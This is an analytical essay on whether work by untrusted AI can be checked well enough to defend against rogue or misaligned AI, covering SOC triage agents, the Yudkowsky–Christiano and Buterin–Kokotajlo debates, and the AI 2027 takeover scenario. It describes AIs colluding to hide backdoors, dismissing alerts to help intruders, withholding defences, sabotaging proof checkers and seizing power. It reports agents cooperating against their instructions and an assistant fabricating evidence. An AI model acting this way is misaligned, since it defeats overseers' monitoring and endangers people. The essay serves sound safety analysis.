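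All five designs missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. For comparison, *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that experienced human analysts miss about 10–15%. The agents often searched for related activity, found nothing, and treated this as evidence that the alert was harmless, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

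Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and, judging from the reported figures, passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. At those rates, it would pass on about 130 of the 10,000 alerts in the example above, and one in 13 of those would be real. Three analysts could examine them in a day.

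That would be an enormous improvement, but the sample was probably much easier than a real queue. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule had fired on anything harmless. Somebody who escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA, though nobody would have known to do this in advance. The result is still weak evidence about quieter attacks, and only two of the alerts involved an intruder gaining extra privileges on a machine.

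Like copies of one model reviewing each other's patches, AIDA's three agents would also give little protection if the model behind them were misaligned.

### What analysts leave to the AI

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied an AI assistant in a working security operations centre at a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for about 14 months and designed the assistant to fit the job. It could search logs and databases and draft a report but could not change anything, and a person made the final decision on every alert.

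Six other analysts used the assistant on the 108 alerts in the study. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of their reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%. In the other 34 cases they deleted the recommendation and took no action, so they never chose a stronger action than the assistant had proposed.

Local knowledge explains many of the disagreements. In fifteen cases, the assistant called an alert uncertain and analysts closed it as harmless, and all fifteen alerts involved the same kind of network tunnel. Such a tunnel looks suspicious in isolation, but the analysts knew that students at the university often set them up. In seven other cases, the assistant judged an alert malicious and the analyst judged it harmless. Banstola and colleagues considered one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgment.

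The analysts hardly used the assistant at first, because they could not tell whether it had looked up what it reported. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each source the assistant consulted. The model could write only text, so it could not have faked the screenshots. Use rose from 1.4% of alerts in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four, although the researchers also improved the layout of the assistant's reports in that period. The screenshots, which the model did not control, let analysts check the evidence easily, but did not show whether it amounted to an attack.

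The three main users thought the assistant saved them 30–50% of their time. However, they chose which alerts to give it, and no independent expert later checked their decisions, so some alerts that everyone agreed were harmless may not have been. In one report the assistant invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst discovered only by asking where it had come from. These were experienced analysts using an unofficial tool, so they had reason to be careful. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern among the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

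### Acting on other people's machines

The university's analysts at least had permission to defend the network. Some attacks spread through machines whose owners do nothing about them, which tempts others to access the machines and fix the problem themselves.

In August 2003 the Blaster worm was copying itself between Windows computers through a flaw for which Microsoft had already published a patch. Within about a week, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, removed Blaster and downloaded the patch. Welchia was also programmed to delete itself at the start of 2004.

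Each copy of Welchia searched for computers to fix by sending pings, small messages used to check whether a machine is there. Smarter MSP, a trade blog, reports that this traffic shut down the US Navy's unclassified computer system, which Blaster had not infected, and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand. Theresa Rowe's *Urgent* (2003) reports that it effectively stopped all traffic on Oakland University's network, though a power cut was partly responsible. Redmond Channel Partner's *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003) adds that Welchia crashed a Windows service on some machines and installed a file server on every machine it infected, making those machines less secure.

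Doug Pearson (2003), who coordinated network security for American universities, passed on reports that blocking all pings to stop those from Welchia also broke a Microsoft network service. He advised administrators to block only pings of the size that Welchia sent.

Welchia might have looked like a success if its author had counted only the computers it patched. A trial on a few machines would probably not have revealed the danger either, because a few copies send little traffic. Welchia's best feature was its expiry date. *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (Van Dussen, 2004) estimates that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines before the worm began removing itself.

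In April 2026, the FBI handled the same kind of job very differently. Russian military intelligence had taken over home and office routers and changed a setting so that some users trying to reach sites such as their email were sent to fake ones that stole their passwords. In Operation Masquerade, a court allowed the FBI to send commands to the affected routers in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the commands collected evidence, restored the setting and closed the route the intruders had used. The government had first tested the commands on the affected router models, and owners could reverse the changes by resetting the router.

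The commands did not copy themselves to other machines, and the department says the routers otherwise worked normally and it collected none of the users' content. This is the department's own account, but testing the commands on the same models of router is a good check, so an untrusted AI could have written them. No test could settle whether the FBI should enter thousands of people's routers. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* points out that the owners did not know beforehand and that the FBI got in by the same method as the intruders.

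PubKGroup describes a 2021 operation on Microsoft Exchange email servers as the first known case in which the FBI removed malicious software without first telling the owners, and reports worries in the industry about the precedent. The FBI has since carried out similar operations. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that a court-authorised operation had deleted the malicious program PlugX from more than 4,200 American computers. In November 2026 it announced the removal of another program from over 100 servers in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

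These responses were slow. Gootloader had been infecting computers since 2018, and the Russian operation dated from at least 2024. Lumen, a network company cited by iTnews, counted more than 18,000 affected routers by December 2025, about four months before the FBI acted. These dates do not show how much of the delay was due to investigation and how much to legal work, but the intruders kept stealing passwords during both.

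### Finding and stopping rogue AIs

Removing PlugX is a fairly well-defined task, because investigators know what the program looks like and can confirm that it is gone. Removing a stolen copy of a known AI model might be similar, since investigators could search for the model's files. But a rogue AI could rent computing power through an ordinary account and look much like any company's automated assistant. Its network traffic might not reveal its goals or show that nobody had authorised its actions. Even OpenAI, with access to its own agents' records, did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until it was over.

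False alarms also do more harm when the response is to shut something down. With the error rates in the earlier example, a monitor watching a million AI agents, 10 of them rogue, would flag about 10,000 harmless agents. Disconnecting them all could interrupt thousands of businesses, including hospitals and banks. A rogue AI might cause this deliberately by making other companies' agents look dangerous.

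Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues more broadly that well-behaved AIs would often fail to protect people from rogue ones. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) He thinks attack may be easier than defence, so defenders would have to prevent dangerous AGIs from existing or spreading, not just harden their own systems. This could require aggressive acts against other people's computers and projects. Even people who had a good AGI might not trust it enough to let it do this, and responsible people would be especially reluctant.

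Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He sees only extreme options left: forcibly stopping anyone from building AGI, letting a friendly AGI act without people being able to correct it, or setting up a huge defence system after a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these.

The argument's first step is uncertain, since attack may not be easier than defence in every field. The FBI's operations are also evidence that people will authorise fairly intrusive acts if the target is narrow enough. But most owners would presumably be glad to have PlugX removed. A company or government that had spent billions on an AI project would fight to keep it, and an American court could not authorise the FBI to shut down a project in China. So the FBI's record is weak evidence against Byrnes in the highest-stakes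 cases.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives a more hopeful view of whether people would take such a step. It describes a scenario in which the owners of an AGI declare a worldwide halt to further development and use the AGI to enforce it, with as little force as possible. However, the plan depends on an AGI that already does what its operators intend, which is the alignment that checkable work was supposed to make unnecessary.

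### When people could leave strategy to AIs

Somebody would also have to decide which projects to stop, how much force to risk, and when to spend time on safety instead of getting ahead of a rival. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what would have to be true before people handed such decisions to AIs. By full deference he means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and choosing strategy. For this to go well:

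- The AIs must not be scheming, or secretly working against people while appearing to cooperate.
- They must faithfully pursue people's interests on huge, open-ended tasks that people cannot check and that differ greatly from anything people could check during training.
- They need good judgment where feedback is poor or absent, for example in foreseeing safety problems or deciding when to build more capable AI.
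- They must remain corrigible, meaning that a group of people can still correct them, and leave long-term questions about values to humans.
- They have to deal with outside threats, including rogue AIs and biological weapons, before those threats become catastrophic.

The second condition is close to a definition of general alignment, which no number of patching tests would establish.

Greenblatt thinks the first AIs don't have to be perfect, because AIs that are aligned and wise enough could make their successors more so. He tentatively gives such AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they have about a month's lead over other projects. But that estimate assumes the AIs are aligned and wise enough to begin with, and his post mostly leaves scheming as a separate problem for people to solve. He also says that deferring to AIs in a hurry would be very dangerous, even if it were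 the best option left.

People could defer to AIs on some tasks and not others. For example, they could keep making the strategic decisions while AIs did the rest of the work. This suits an AI that is good at checkable work but has untested judgment. Greenblatt expects the arrangement to be temporary, because human decisions could soon become too slow to compete.

### What keeping people in charge costs

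Hospitals, companies and governments have options between letting an AI act without restrictions and having people do everything. They can approve certain actions in advance, require a person to sign off on each action, or give defenders a narrow legal mandate.

Approving actions in advance causes the least delay during an attack. A hospital might let its software disconnect any office laptop that starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute, a common sign of ransomware. Staff could test this rule on spare laptops and exclude the machines that keep patients alive. Some organisations may already approve the dismissal of alerts in advance. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a triage system that learns from analysts' past decisions and closes harmless alerts automatically.

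Writing and testing the rules takes time, and they are of little use against an attack nobody foresaw. An intruder who learns the hospital's limit can encrypt files slowly enough to stay under it, or trigger the rule on purpose to disconnect the whole office. The hospital could limit the damage by letting the software disconnect only, say, 20 laptops an hour without human approval, but a real outbreak could then spread faster than the software could disconnect laptops while the staff were asleep.

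Human sign-off is more flexible but takes minutes if somebody is on duty and hours if not. It can also lead to more missed attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents an illustrative model in which analysts correctly recognise 90% of the attacks they review. The system misses 29 of every 1,000 attacks when analysts review only a small share of alerts, and 115 when they review every alert. Reviewing everything almost eliminates false alarms, but it also means that analysts could mistakenly dismiss any real attack.

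People may do even worse if attacks are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises earlier work in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as the proportion of malicious emails fell. An AI that is almost always right may therefore make its human reviewer less likely to notice its mistakes.

Sign-off also protects mainly against harmful actions, not wrongly dismissed alerts. A person can veto an AI's proposal to disconnect the wrong server, but if they see only the alerts the AI passes on, they won't know what it has dismissed. A misaligned AI could help an intruder by closing a single alert. If analysts re-examined a random 500 of the 10,000 alerts it closed that day, they would have a 5% chance of finding that one. Staging attacks to test the AI would help only if it could not recognise them.

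A narrow legal mandate is the slowest of these safeguards, but probably the most suitable for entering a stranger's computer. It can specify the machines, the permitted changes and an end date, and it makes somebody accountable for side effects. A government could do some of the work early by agreeing on what evidence would justify shutting down a rogue AI's servers, much as NIST (2025), the American standards agency, advises organisations to build incident response into all their operations instead of leaving it until an attack. A judge would still need time to look at the evidence in each case. Greenblatt suggests that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At that speed, a one-day wait for a warrant would give a rogue AI the equivalent of a month to copy itself elsewhere.

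## The dispute over whether checked work can protect the world

Slow warrants and overworked maintainers are practical problems that money and planning could reduce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, thinks checked work would fail even without them. He gives his reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), and Christiano replied the same month. They disagree about whether people could check the AI work that matters most. A later debate, over a 2025 essay by Buterin, is about whether misaligned AIs would produce the right defences at all.

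### Why Yudkowsky thinks people cannot check the decisive work

In Yudkowsky's view, a company that keeps its own AI harmless has achieved little if a less careful competitor builds a dangerous one six months later. He argues that somebody therefore has to use an AI to perform a pivotal act, his term for a single action that would end the danger from misaligned AI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this and offers it only as a rough guide to how powerful the AI would have to be.

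Yudkowsky has already objected to proposals to use AI only for safe, narrow tasks. He argues that any such task either needs dangerous abilities after all or does not stop the competitor. His example is a sponge, which is very safe but prevents nothing.

Points 28 to 30 of his list then argue that people could not check a pivotal act before carrying it out:

1. The AI is better than people in the field where it works, so it considers options that they would not think of.
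2. Its output takes effect in the real world, which people only partly understand. They cannot tell by inspecting the output whether the consequences will be good.
3. If people cannot already perform a pivotal act themselves, the AI's plan for one must rely on facts they do not know.
4. So they cannot work out everything the plan would do.

He concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". He adds that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

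Yudkowsky uses an air conditioner as an illustration. People in the thirteenth century who were shown the design would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they do not know. They could check that it works by standing in front of it, but they could not check whether it does anything else. Even twentieth-century engineers took more than forty years to discover that the refrigerants in many cooling machines were damaging the ozone layer.

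The second premise is too broad because it treats all outputs alike. A person can check two prime factors by multiplying them, without understanding the world, and no amount of intelligence will make the wrong factors multiply to the right number. Yudkowsky allows for something like this when he says a superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe. The AI's greater knowledge matters less when its output can affect the world in fewer ways, which is why Dalrymple wants to allow only one acceptable design for a mask.

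The third premise does not account for work that people understand but cannot do enough of. Programmers know how to fix most software flaws, but there are too few programmers to fix them all. An AI could write a million ordinary patches just by working faster than people do, and a competent reviewer could follow each one. Yudkowsky could reply that a million patches would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He is probably right, so his argument against checked work depends heavily on whether protection requires a pivotal act.

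### Christiano's reply

Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that aligned AIs could reduce the danger in several ways, none decisive alone. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that misaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy", meaning the easy opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He also thinks the search for pivotal acts, such as destroying everyone else's chips, gives AI companies bad ideas. A company powerful enough to do that could dictate almost anything to the world, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence.

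This weakens the case for a pivotal act, but it gives only limited support to checked work, because Christiano is describing what *aligned* AIs could do. A misaligned AI might still help with some of it. For example, people could repeat an experiment that demonstrates a danger even if a misaligned AI designed it. But economic competition uses up free energy safely only if the AIs that gain money and influence can be trusted with them.

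The two men also expect different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky often describes an AI that can build molecular machines and overpower humanity all at once. Christiano expects weaker AIs to come first and either cause less exotic disasters or greatly speed up human research. He also thinks these AIs may know much of what people know, only slightly better. People would then check work a little beyond their own ability, with help from the previous generation of AIs, rather than receive a plan that nobody could follow.

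He agrees with Yudkowsky that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful misaligned AIs were already running on a server farm. So they disagree about how much useful work people could get from AIs and check before then.

Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research. For example, he says it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and much easier to test a quantum computer than to build one. He thinks the same is true of philosophy and ideas about alignment, though he admits the evidence there is less objective.

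Another reader asked whether this still holds when the producer is trying to deceive the checker. Christiano used computer chips as an example, arguing that somebody who tries to make a chip that people will *think* is useful will usually end up making a useful chip, because a convincing fake is harder to make than a real one. He added that if somebody did make a convincing fake, recognising a correct explanation of its flaws would be easier than designing the fake.

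That is a good argument about chips that don't work, but a saboteur would be more likely to make a chip that works very well and also has a backdoor. Most of the effort would go into making the chip work, and adding the backdoor might take little more. XZ Utils, for example, compressed files correctly while it contained a backdoor.

### "Easier than producing" does not mean "easy"

Wentworth, who also objected to Leike's plan for automating alignment research, thinks most people are poor at checking even ordinary purchases. In 2024 he listed household items such as his keyboard, chair, water bottle and refrigerator. He wrote that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw he had never noticed that would have been worth the cost of fixing. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

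One of his examples is a sore neck. The chair, desk and screen may be slightly out of position, so a person unconsciously tilts their head to see properly. The pain comes hours later, and they have to investigate to find the cause. Another example is the portable air conditioner. A unit with a single hose blows indoor air out of the window, and warm air leaks in from elsewhere to replace it, but the buyer feels cold air from the machine and is satisfied.

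Wentworth expects the same when people hand alignment research to AIs. The work will look good but have serious flaws in places where people don't know to look. Knowing where to look would take much of the expertise they had hoped to get from the AIs.

The main reply was that Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is easy, whereas Christiano had claimed only that it is easier than producing. A refrigerator with hidden flaws counts against Christiano's claim only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than finding those flaws, and for almost everyone it would not be.

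This reply is correct, but Christiano's comparison is not enough to support the checkable-work claim. Suppose a program takes 1,000 hours to write, while a review takes 10 hours and catches 95% of planted flaws. Checking is then 100 times faster than writing, but it misses one planted flaw in 20. Wentworth made a similar point in reply to his critics. He claimed only that one hard-to-check property of an AI is enough to cause disaster if people's survival depends on it, not that all the important properties are hard to check.

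However, household goods are a harsh test of checking, because most people spend only a few minutes choosing a chair and no institution pays experts to look for its flaws. Vaccines get far more scrutiny, and their trials find many flaws that ordinary buyers would miss. Wentworth's examples show that casual checking works badly, but they are weaker evidence that careful checking would fail. Even so, the trials of the RotaShield vaccine did not settle whether it caused bowel blockages.

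### What the mathematics of checking shows

Some of the confidence that checking is easy comes from computer science, where prime factors are a standard example. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that when a number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes, finding those primes is practically impossible but checking them takes a split second.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly, in the same sense. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

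Wentworth pointed out in 2022 that the comparison with NP is less encouraging than it sounds, because NP contains only problems whose answers are quick to check. Even if checking is easier than solving for those problems, it doesn't follow that a vaccine design or a plan to protect a country would be easy to check.

He gave an example in which checking is harder than writing. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Christiano replied that the checker does not need such a method, because it can reject any program that might not stop and ask for a simpler one. This is a sensible policy for an untrusted AI, and it is why some engineers prefer small patches and one-page specifications. It also means giving up any defence that is too complicated for the AI to explain.

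A more serious difficulty is that ruling out flaws is harder than finding one. A single crashing input proves a flaw exists, but an input of just 32 bytes has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to test. Even a formal proof rules out only the flaws that somebody has defined.

Checking a defensive plan is harder still when other people or AIs can respond to it. Suppose a plan takes ten steps and the attacker has ten possible replies to each. Events could then unfold in ten billion ways, and a plan that works in most of them may still fail against an opponent who chooses the replies that are worst for the defender. A real attacker would also have options that nobody had listed.

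Calculation would not help with many questions because they are not mathematical. Wentworth said he could not write a test to identify the refrigerator that best fits his long-term values, because he does not know those values precisely. If an AI gave him a proof that one refrigerator was best, he could not tell whether its assumptions about him were right. The same problem applies to the question "Will this protect people without harming them in some other way?" Part of it can be turned into mathematics, but people have to judge whether what they left out matters.

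*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicts that AI will become much better at tasks whose results can be checked. Breaking into a computer is one of those tasks, because the intruder knows at once whether it worked. Securing a computer is harder to check, since the defender can confirm only that particular attacks fail. If the prediction is right, training may improve AI attackers faster than AI defenders.

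### AIs that check other AIs

To rule out flaws, Christiano proposes having AIs look for them. An attacker can hide a flaw anywhere in a program, so a human reviewer has to search all of it. If an AI points to the flaw, the reviewer only has to check that spot. Christiano knew of no software flaw that an expert would struggle to recognise once it was explained. He had looked at entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, and found that ordinary people could understand the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

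Wentworth replied that Christiano would not have noticed the exceptions, because nobody will add a flaw to a list of known flaws if it is so subtle that people don't believe the explanation. Christiano thought this was testable, since an AI that claims to have found a way into a computer can prove it by getting in, even if nobody follows the explanation. Christiano has the stronger argument for software, but a claim that a plan would lead to disaster in ten years can't be tested this way.

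The AI looking for flaws also has to report them. Yudkowsky argues in point 35 of his list that sufficiently intelligent AIs would cooperate with one another even if people set them up as rivals. In his example, people ask an AI that wants to fill the universe with staples to design molecular machines, and they ask another that wants paperclips to check the design. The designer promises half of the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can confirm that the designer will keep its promise, both do better by deceiving people than by serving them.

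This version requires each AI to reason reliably about the other's code, which Yudkowsky says AIs of human-level intelligence could not do. In his simpler version, the designer hides a new superintelligence inside the machines, where people cannot see it. The checker can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe fairly.

The example is extreme, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated against their instructions without anything so elaborate. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether AIs with different goals would cooperate. It is fairly strong evidence that copies of one model are not independent checkers.

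Cooperation among AIs to hide a flaw is also fragile. If five AIs review a patch and four keep quiet about a backdoor, the fifth can still reveal it by showing how to get in. This requires only that one AI has a reason to speak up, and people don't need to know which AI is honest.

### Buterin's list of defences

Even a perfect checker cannot protect the world if nobody builds the right defence. The main debate about this began with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, the leading American company, called OpenBrain, trains a misaligned superintelligence and mistakes it for an aligned one. The superintelligence makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the two become a single system called Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered germs, triggers the germs with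 a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors.

In an essay reposted by Kokotajlo (2025) in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Buterin finds this ending implausible. His main objection is that the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If technology advances that fast, he argues, the second-strongest AI could fit ordinary buildings with better air filters and sensors.

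He proposes several defences against germs:

- Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light to clean indoor air.
- Tests that run constantly and tell people within hours that they are infected.
- Genetic sequencing that picks up unfamiliar viruses, which ordinary PCR tests cannot do because they look for known sequences.
- Ways to strengthen the immune system that work against many diseases and that people can manufacture locally.

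Buterin estimates that clean air would reduce transmission by a factor of 4, early warnings by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to airway immunity by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to 18, and he puts the overall reduction at a factor of perhaps 10 to 20. He thinks that would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

Measles is a borderline case because, without any immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, and an outbreak shrinks only if that number falls below one. Reducing that number by a factor of 18 brings it to between 0.7 and 1, while a factor of 10 leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease keeps spreading.

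The estimate also assumes that almost everyone has these defences. Suppose clean air reaches only the places where half of all transmission happens. Transmission then falls to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5% of its original level, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The combined factor drops from 18 to about 7. That would still stop the original strain of COVID-19, which each infected person passed to about three others, but not measles or a germ designed to spread as easily.

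Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in computer security, because developers will run the best AI flaw-finders on their own code before they release it. He bases this partly on a graph of falling error rates that an AI research tool compiled. The graph is thin evidence, but he made a fuller case in his 2026 essay on formal verification. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have personal AIs that run on their own devices and warn them of attempts to deceive them. If time is short, he thinks politicians, officials and programmers in important positions should get these first.

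An AI that nobody trusts could do much of this work, because engineers can measure how many particles a filter removes or how many germs a lamp kills, whatever the designer's motives. The personal AIs are different because Buterin wants them to be "explicitly loyal" to their users, and loyalty in conversations on every subject is close to general alignment. Kokotajlo replied that in the scenario's worse ending, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

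Buterin hopes his defences would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it would not risk an attack that might partly fail. This is reasonable if the AI has something to lose by waiting, but less so if it can wait until its chances improve. He does not claim that the defences would win a war. They would not stop mosquito-sized drones, for example. He also says they would work only if local authorities keep control of their own physical security and the attacker can neither hack all the defences at once nor persuade people that they need no defences.

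### Would misaligned AIs build the right defences?

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who commented under Kokotajlo's repost, objected that in *AI 2027* all these defences would come from AIs, and the best AIs are allied against people. Those AIs could fail to produce a defence that would stop their takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Even having hundreds of AI companies might not help much, since they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

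The two kinds of sabotage need different remedies. If an AI delivers a poor defence, checkers can test it, and a filter that lets germs through will fail. But if the AI never suggests a particular defence, checkers have nothing to reject, and everything it does deliver could be flawless.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggested a way to check whether the AI was leaving out good ideas. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts write their own list of 50 without seeing the AI's. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson doubted that a real company would make this much effort and was unsure how much it would help.

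His proposal would work best for defences that people can already imagine. Suppose an AI leaves out one useful defence, and each human expert has a 30% chance of thinking of it. If ten experts work separately, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the defence depends on science that only the AI has discovered, the chance is close to zero.

Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what a gap meant, because two honest lists would differ in many places and a missing item would prove little. He compared this to OpenAI's relationship with the public. If outside experts listed the ten best ways for the company to avoid gaining too much power, he thought, OpenAI would probably not be doing any of them. Some people would find that alarming, others would think the company had different priorities, and nothing would happen. A misaligned AI could likewise build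 defences conspicuously and leave out only the ones that mattered.

Lukas Finnveden replied that the public is a weak comparison. He argued that OpenAI might ignore a few charities but not the American government and most of society acting together, and that a company's employees have similar power over their own AI. Kokotajlo largely conceded the point for a company whose staff all distrust the AI. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trust the AI and worry more about competitors, while a few lower-level employees are suspicious of it.

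Davidson and Finnveden seem right that distrustful people could limit this kind of sabotage, and the checkable-work claim is meant for people who distrust their AIs. These people can also choose the tasks themselves. Carlsmith and Buterin have named air filters, ultraviolet light and secure software, so an AI can't hide those options. It could still exaggerate the cost of installing the filters or recommend another project. Having a human committee set the priorities would remove much of this influence, but the committee would also lose any information the AI had about threats the committee hadn't considered.

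Lack of funding may be a bigger problem than withholding. In a comment on the repost, which he said he wrote before reading Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He thought that AI should have existed first if defence naturally kept ahead of harm. He added that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. Neither failure required a misaligned AI, since people can fail to build a defence they know about simply because nobody pays for it.

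### Deals and proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

People might try to break up an alliance of misaligned AIs by offering one of them a better deal. Davidson asked why the AIs would cooperate only with each other when any one of them could report the rest for a reward. People can also use courts and contracts to make their promises believable, while an AI planning to seize power is proposing to break the law and deceive its accomplices.

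Finnveden thought such offers were worth making but would not reliably prevent a takeover. People might not offer enough, and AIs could ensure that each kept some bargaining power after a takeover instead of relying on promises. If two AIs accused each other of plotting, people might also be unable to tell which was right. Davidson pointed out that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself elsewhere.

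Thane Ruthenis rejected any deal with a superintelligence. He argued that people could not enforce one, so the AI would betray them as soon as they were no longer useful. He concluded that it would also sabotage any tools people asked it to make to bind it to the agreement. In his view, even mathematical proof would not help, because the AI would exploit errors in the proof checker or mislead people about what the tools did.

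Ruthenis was writing about tools for enforcing a deal, but his objection applies equally to software that an untrusted AI writes and proves correct. Philipp's project found errors in existing proof checkers, so the danger Ruthenis describes is real, but he overstates it. Checking a proof is much simpler than understanding human minds, so a proof checker can be a small program that people write themselves, and they can run several that different teams built. If one of them is correct and runs on sound hardware, even a superintelligence would have no error to exploit.

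The better objection is that people may misunderstand the statement being checked. Extra checkers do not help if they all confirm the wrong statement, as with the sorting program that returns nothing. People can write the statement themselves for a small program, but that is much harder for a tool meant to make a superintelligence keep its commitments.

### Disagreements that depend on facts

Logic can resolve only part of the dispute, and the rest depends on how AI develops and how people use it. Christiano's comparison does not show that people would catch every dangerous flaw. Yudkowsky's premises leave open whether people can check some useful work. Testing finished work also cannot reveal a defence that an AI withheld.

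Whether rivals can defend against the strongest AI depends heavily on how far behind it they are. Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with an aligned AI could prepare defences against any particular attack, such as a bioweapon. But he thinks that being six months behind would probably be fatal, and that making an AI aligned would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replied that building factories and other infrastructure takes years, even for an AI planning a takeover, so a delay of six months seemed tolerable. They could both be right about different attacks, since six months is ample time for an AI to break into a computer but a short time to build an army of robots.

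Time matters for the same reason. Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027. He says his case is stronger the later it arrives, and Kokotajlo accepts this. A reader commenting on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* says it would be hard to stop at something like Carlsmith's "sweet spot", where an AI can do research alone but is not yet much more capable than people. If AIs pass through that stage in a few weeks, there would be too little of this research even if Christiano is right about how well people can check it.

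It is also unclear whether everything can be hardened. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because whoever hunts them needs dangerous power over everyone else. Kokotajlo shares this preference but doubts it is always possible. He notes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armour all the time. A country with a perfectly secure electricity grid could still lose to an AI with a large enough army.

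Kokotajlo therefore thinks the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, though weaker ones may not have to be. He challenged Buterin to write a rival year-by-year scenario in which the defences succeed, and to specify who builds them. He expected timing to be a problem, because by the time anyone could build an AI that protects politicians from manipulation, OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining the people building the protective one.
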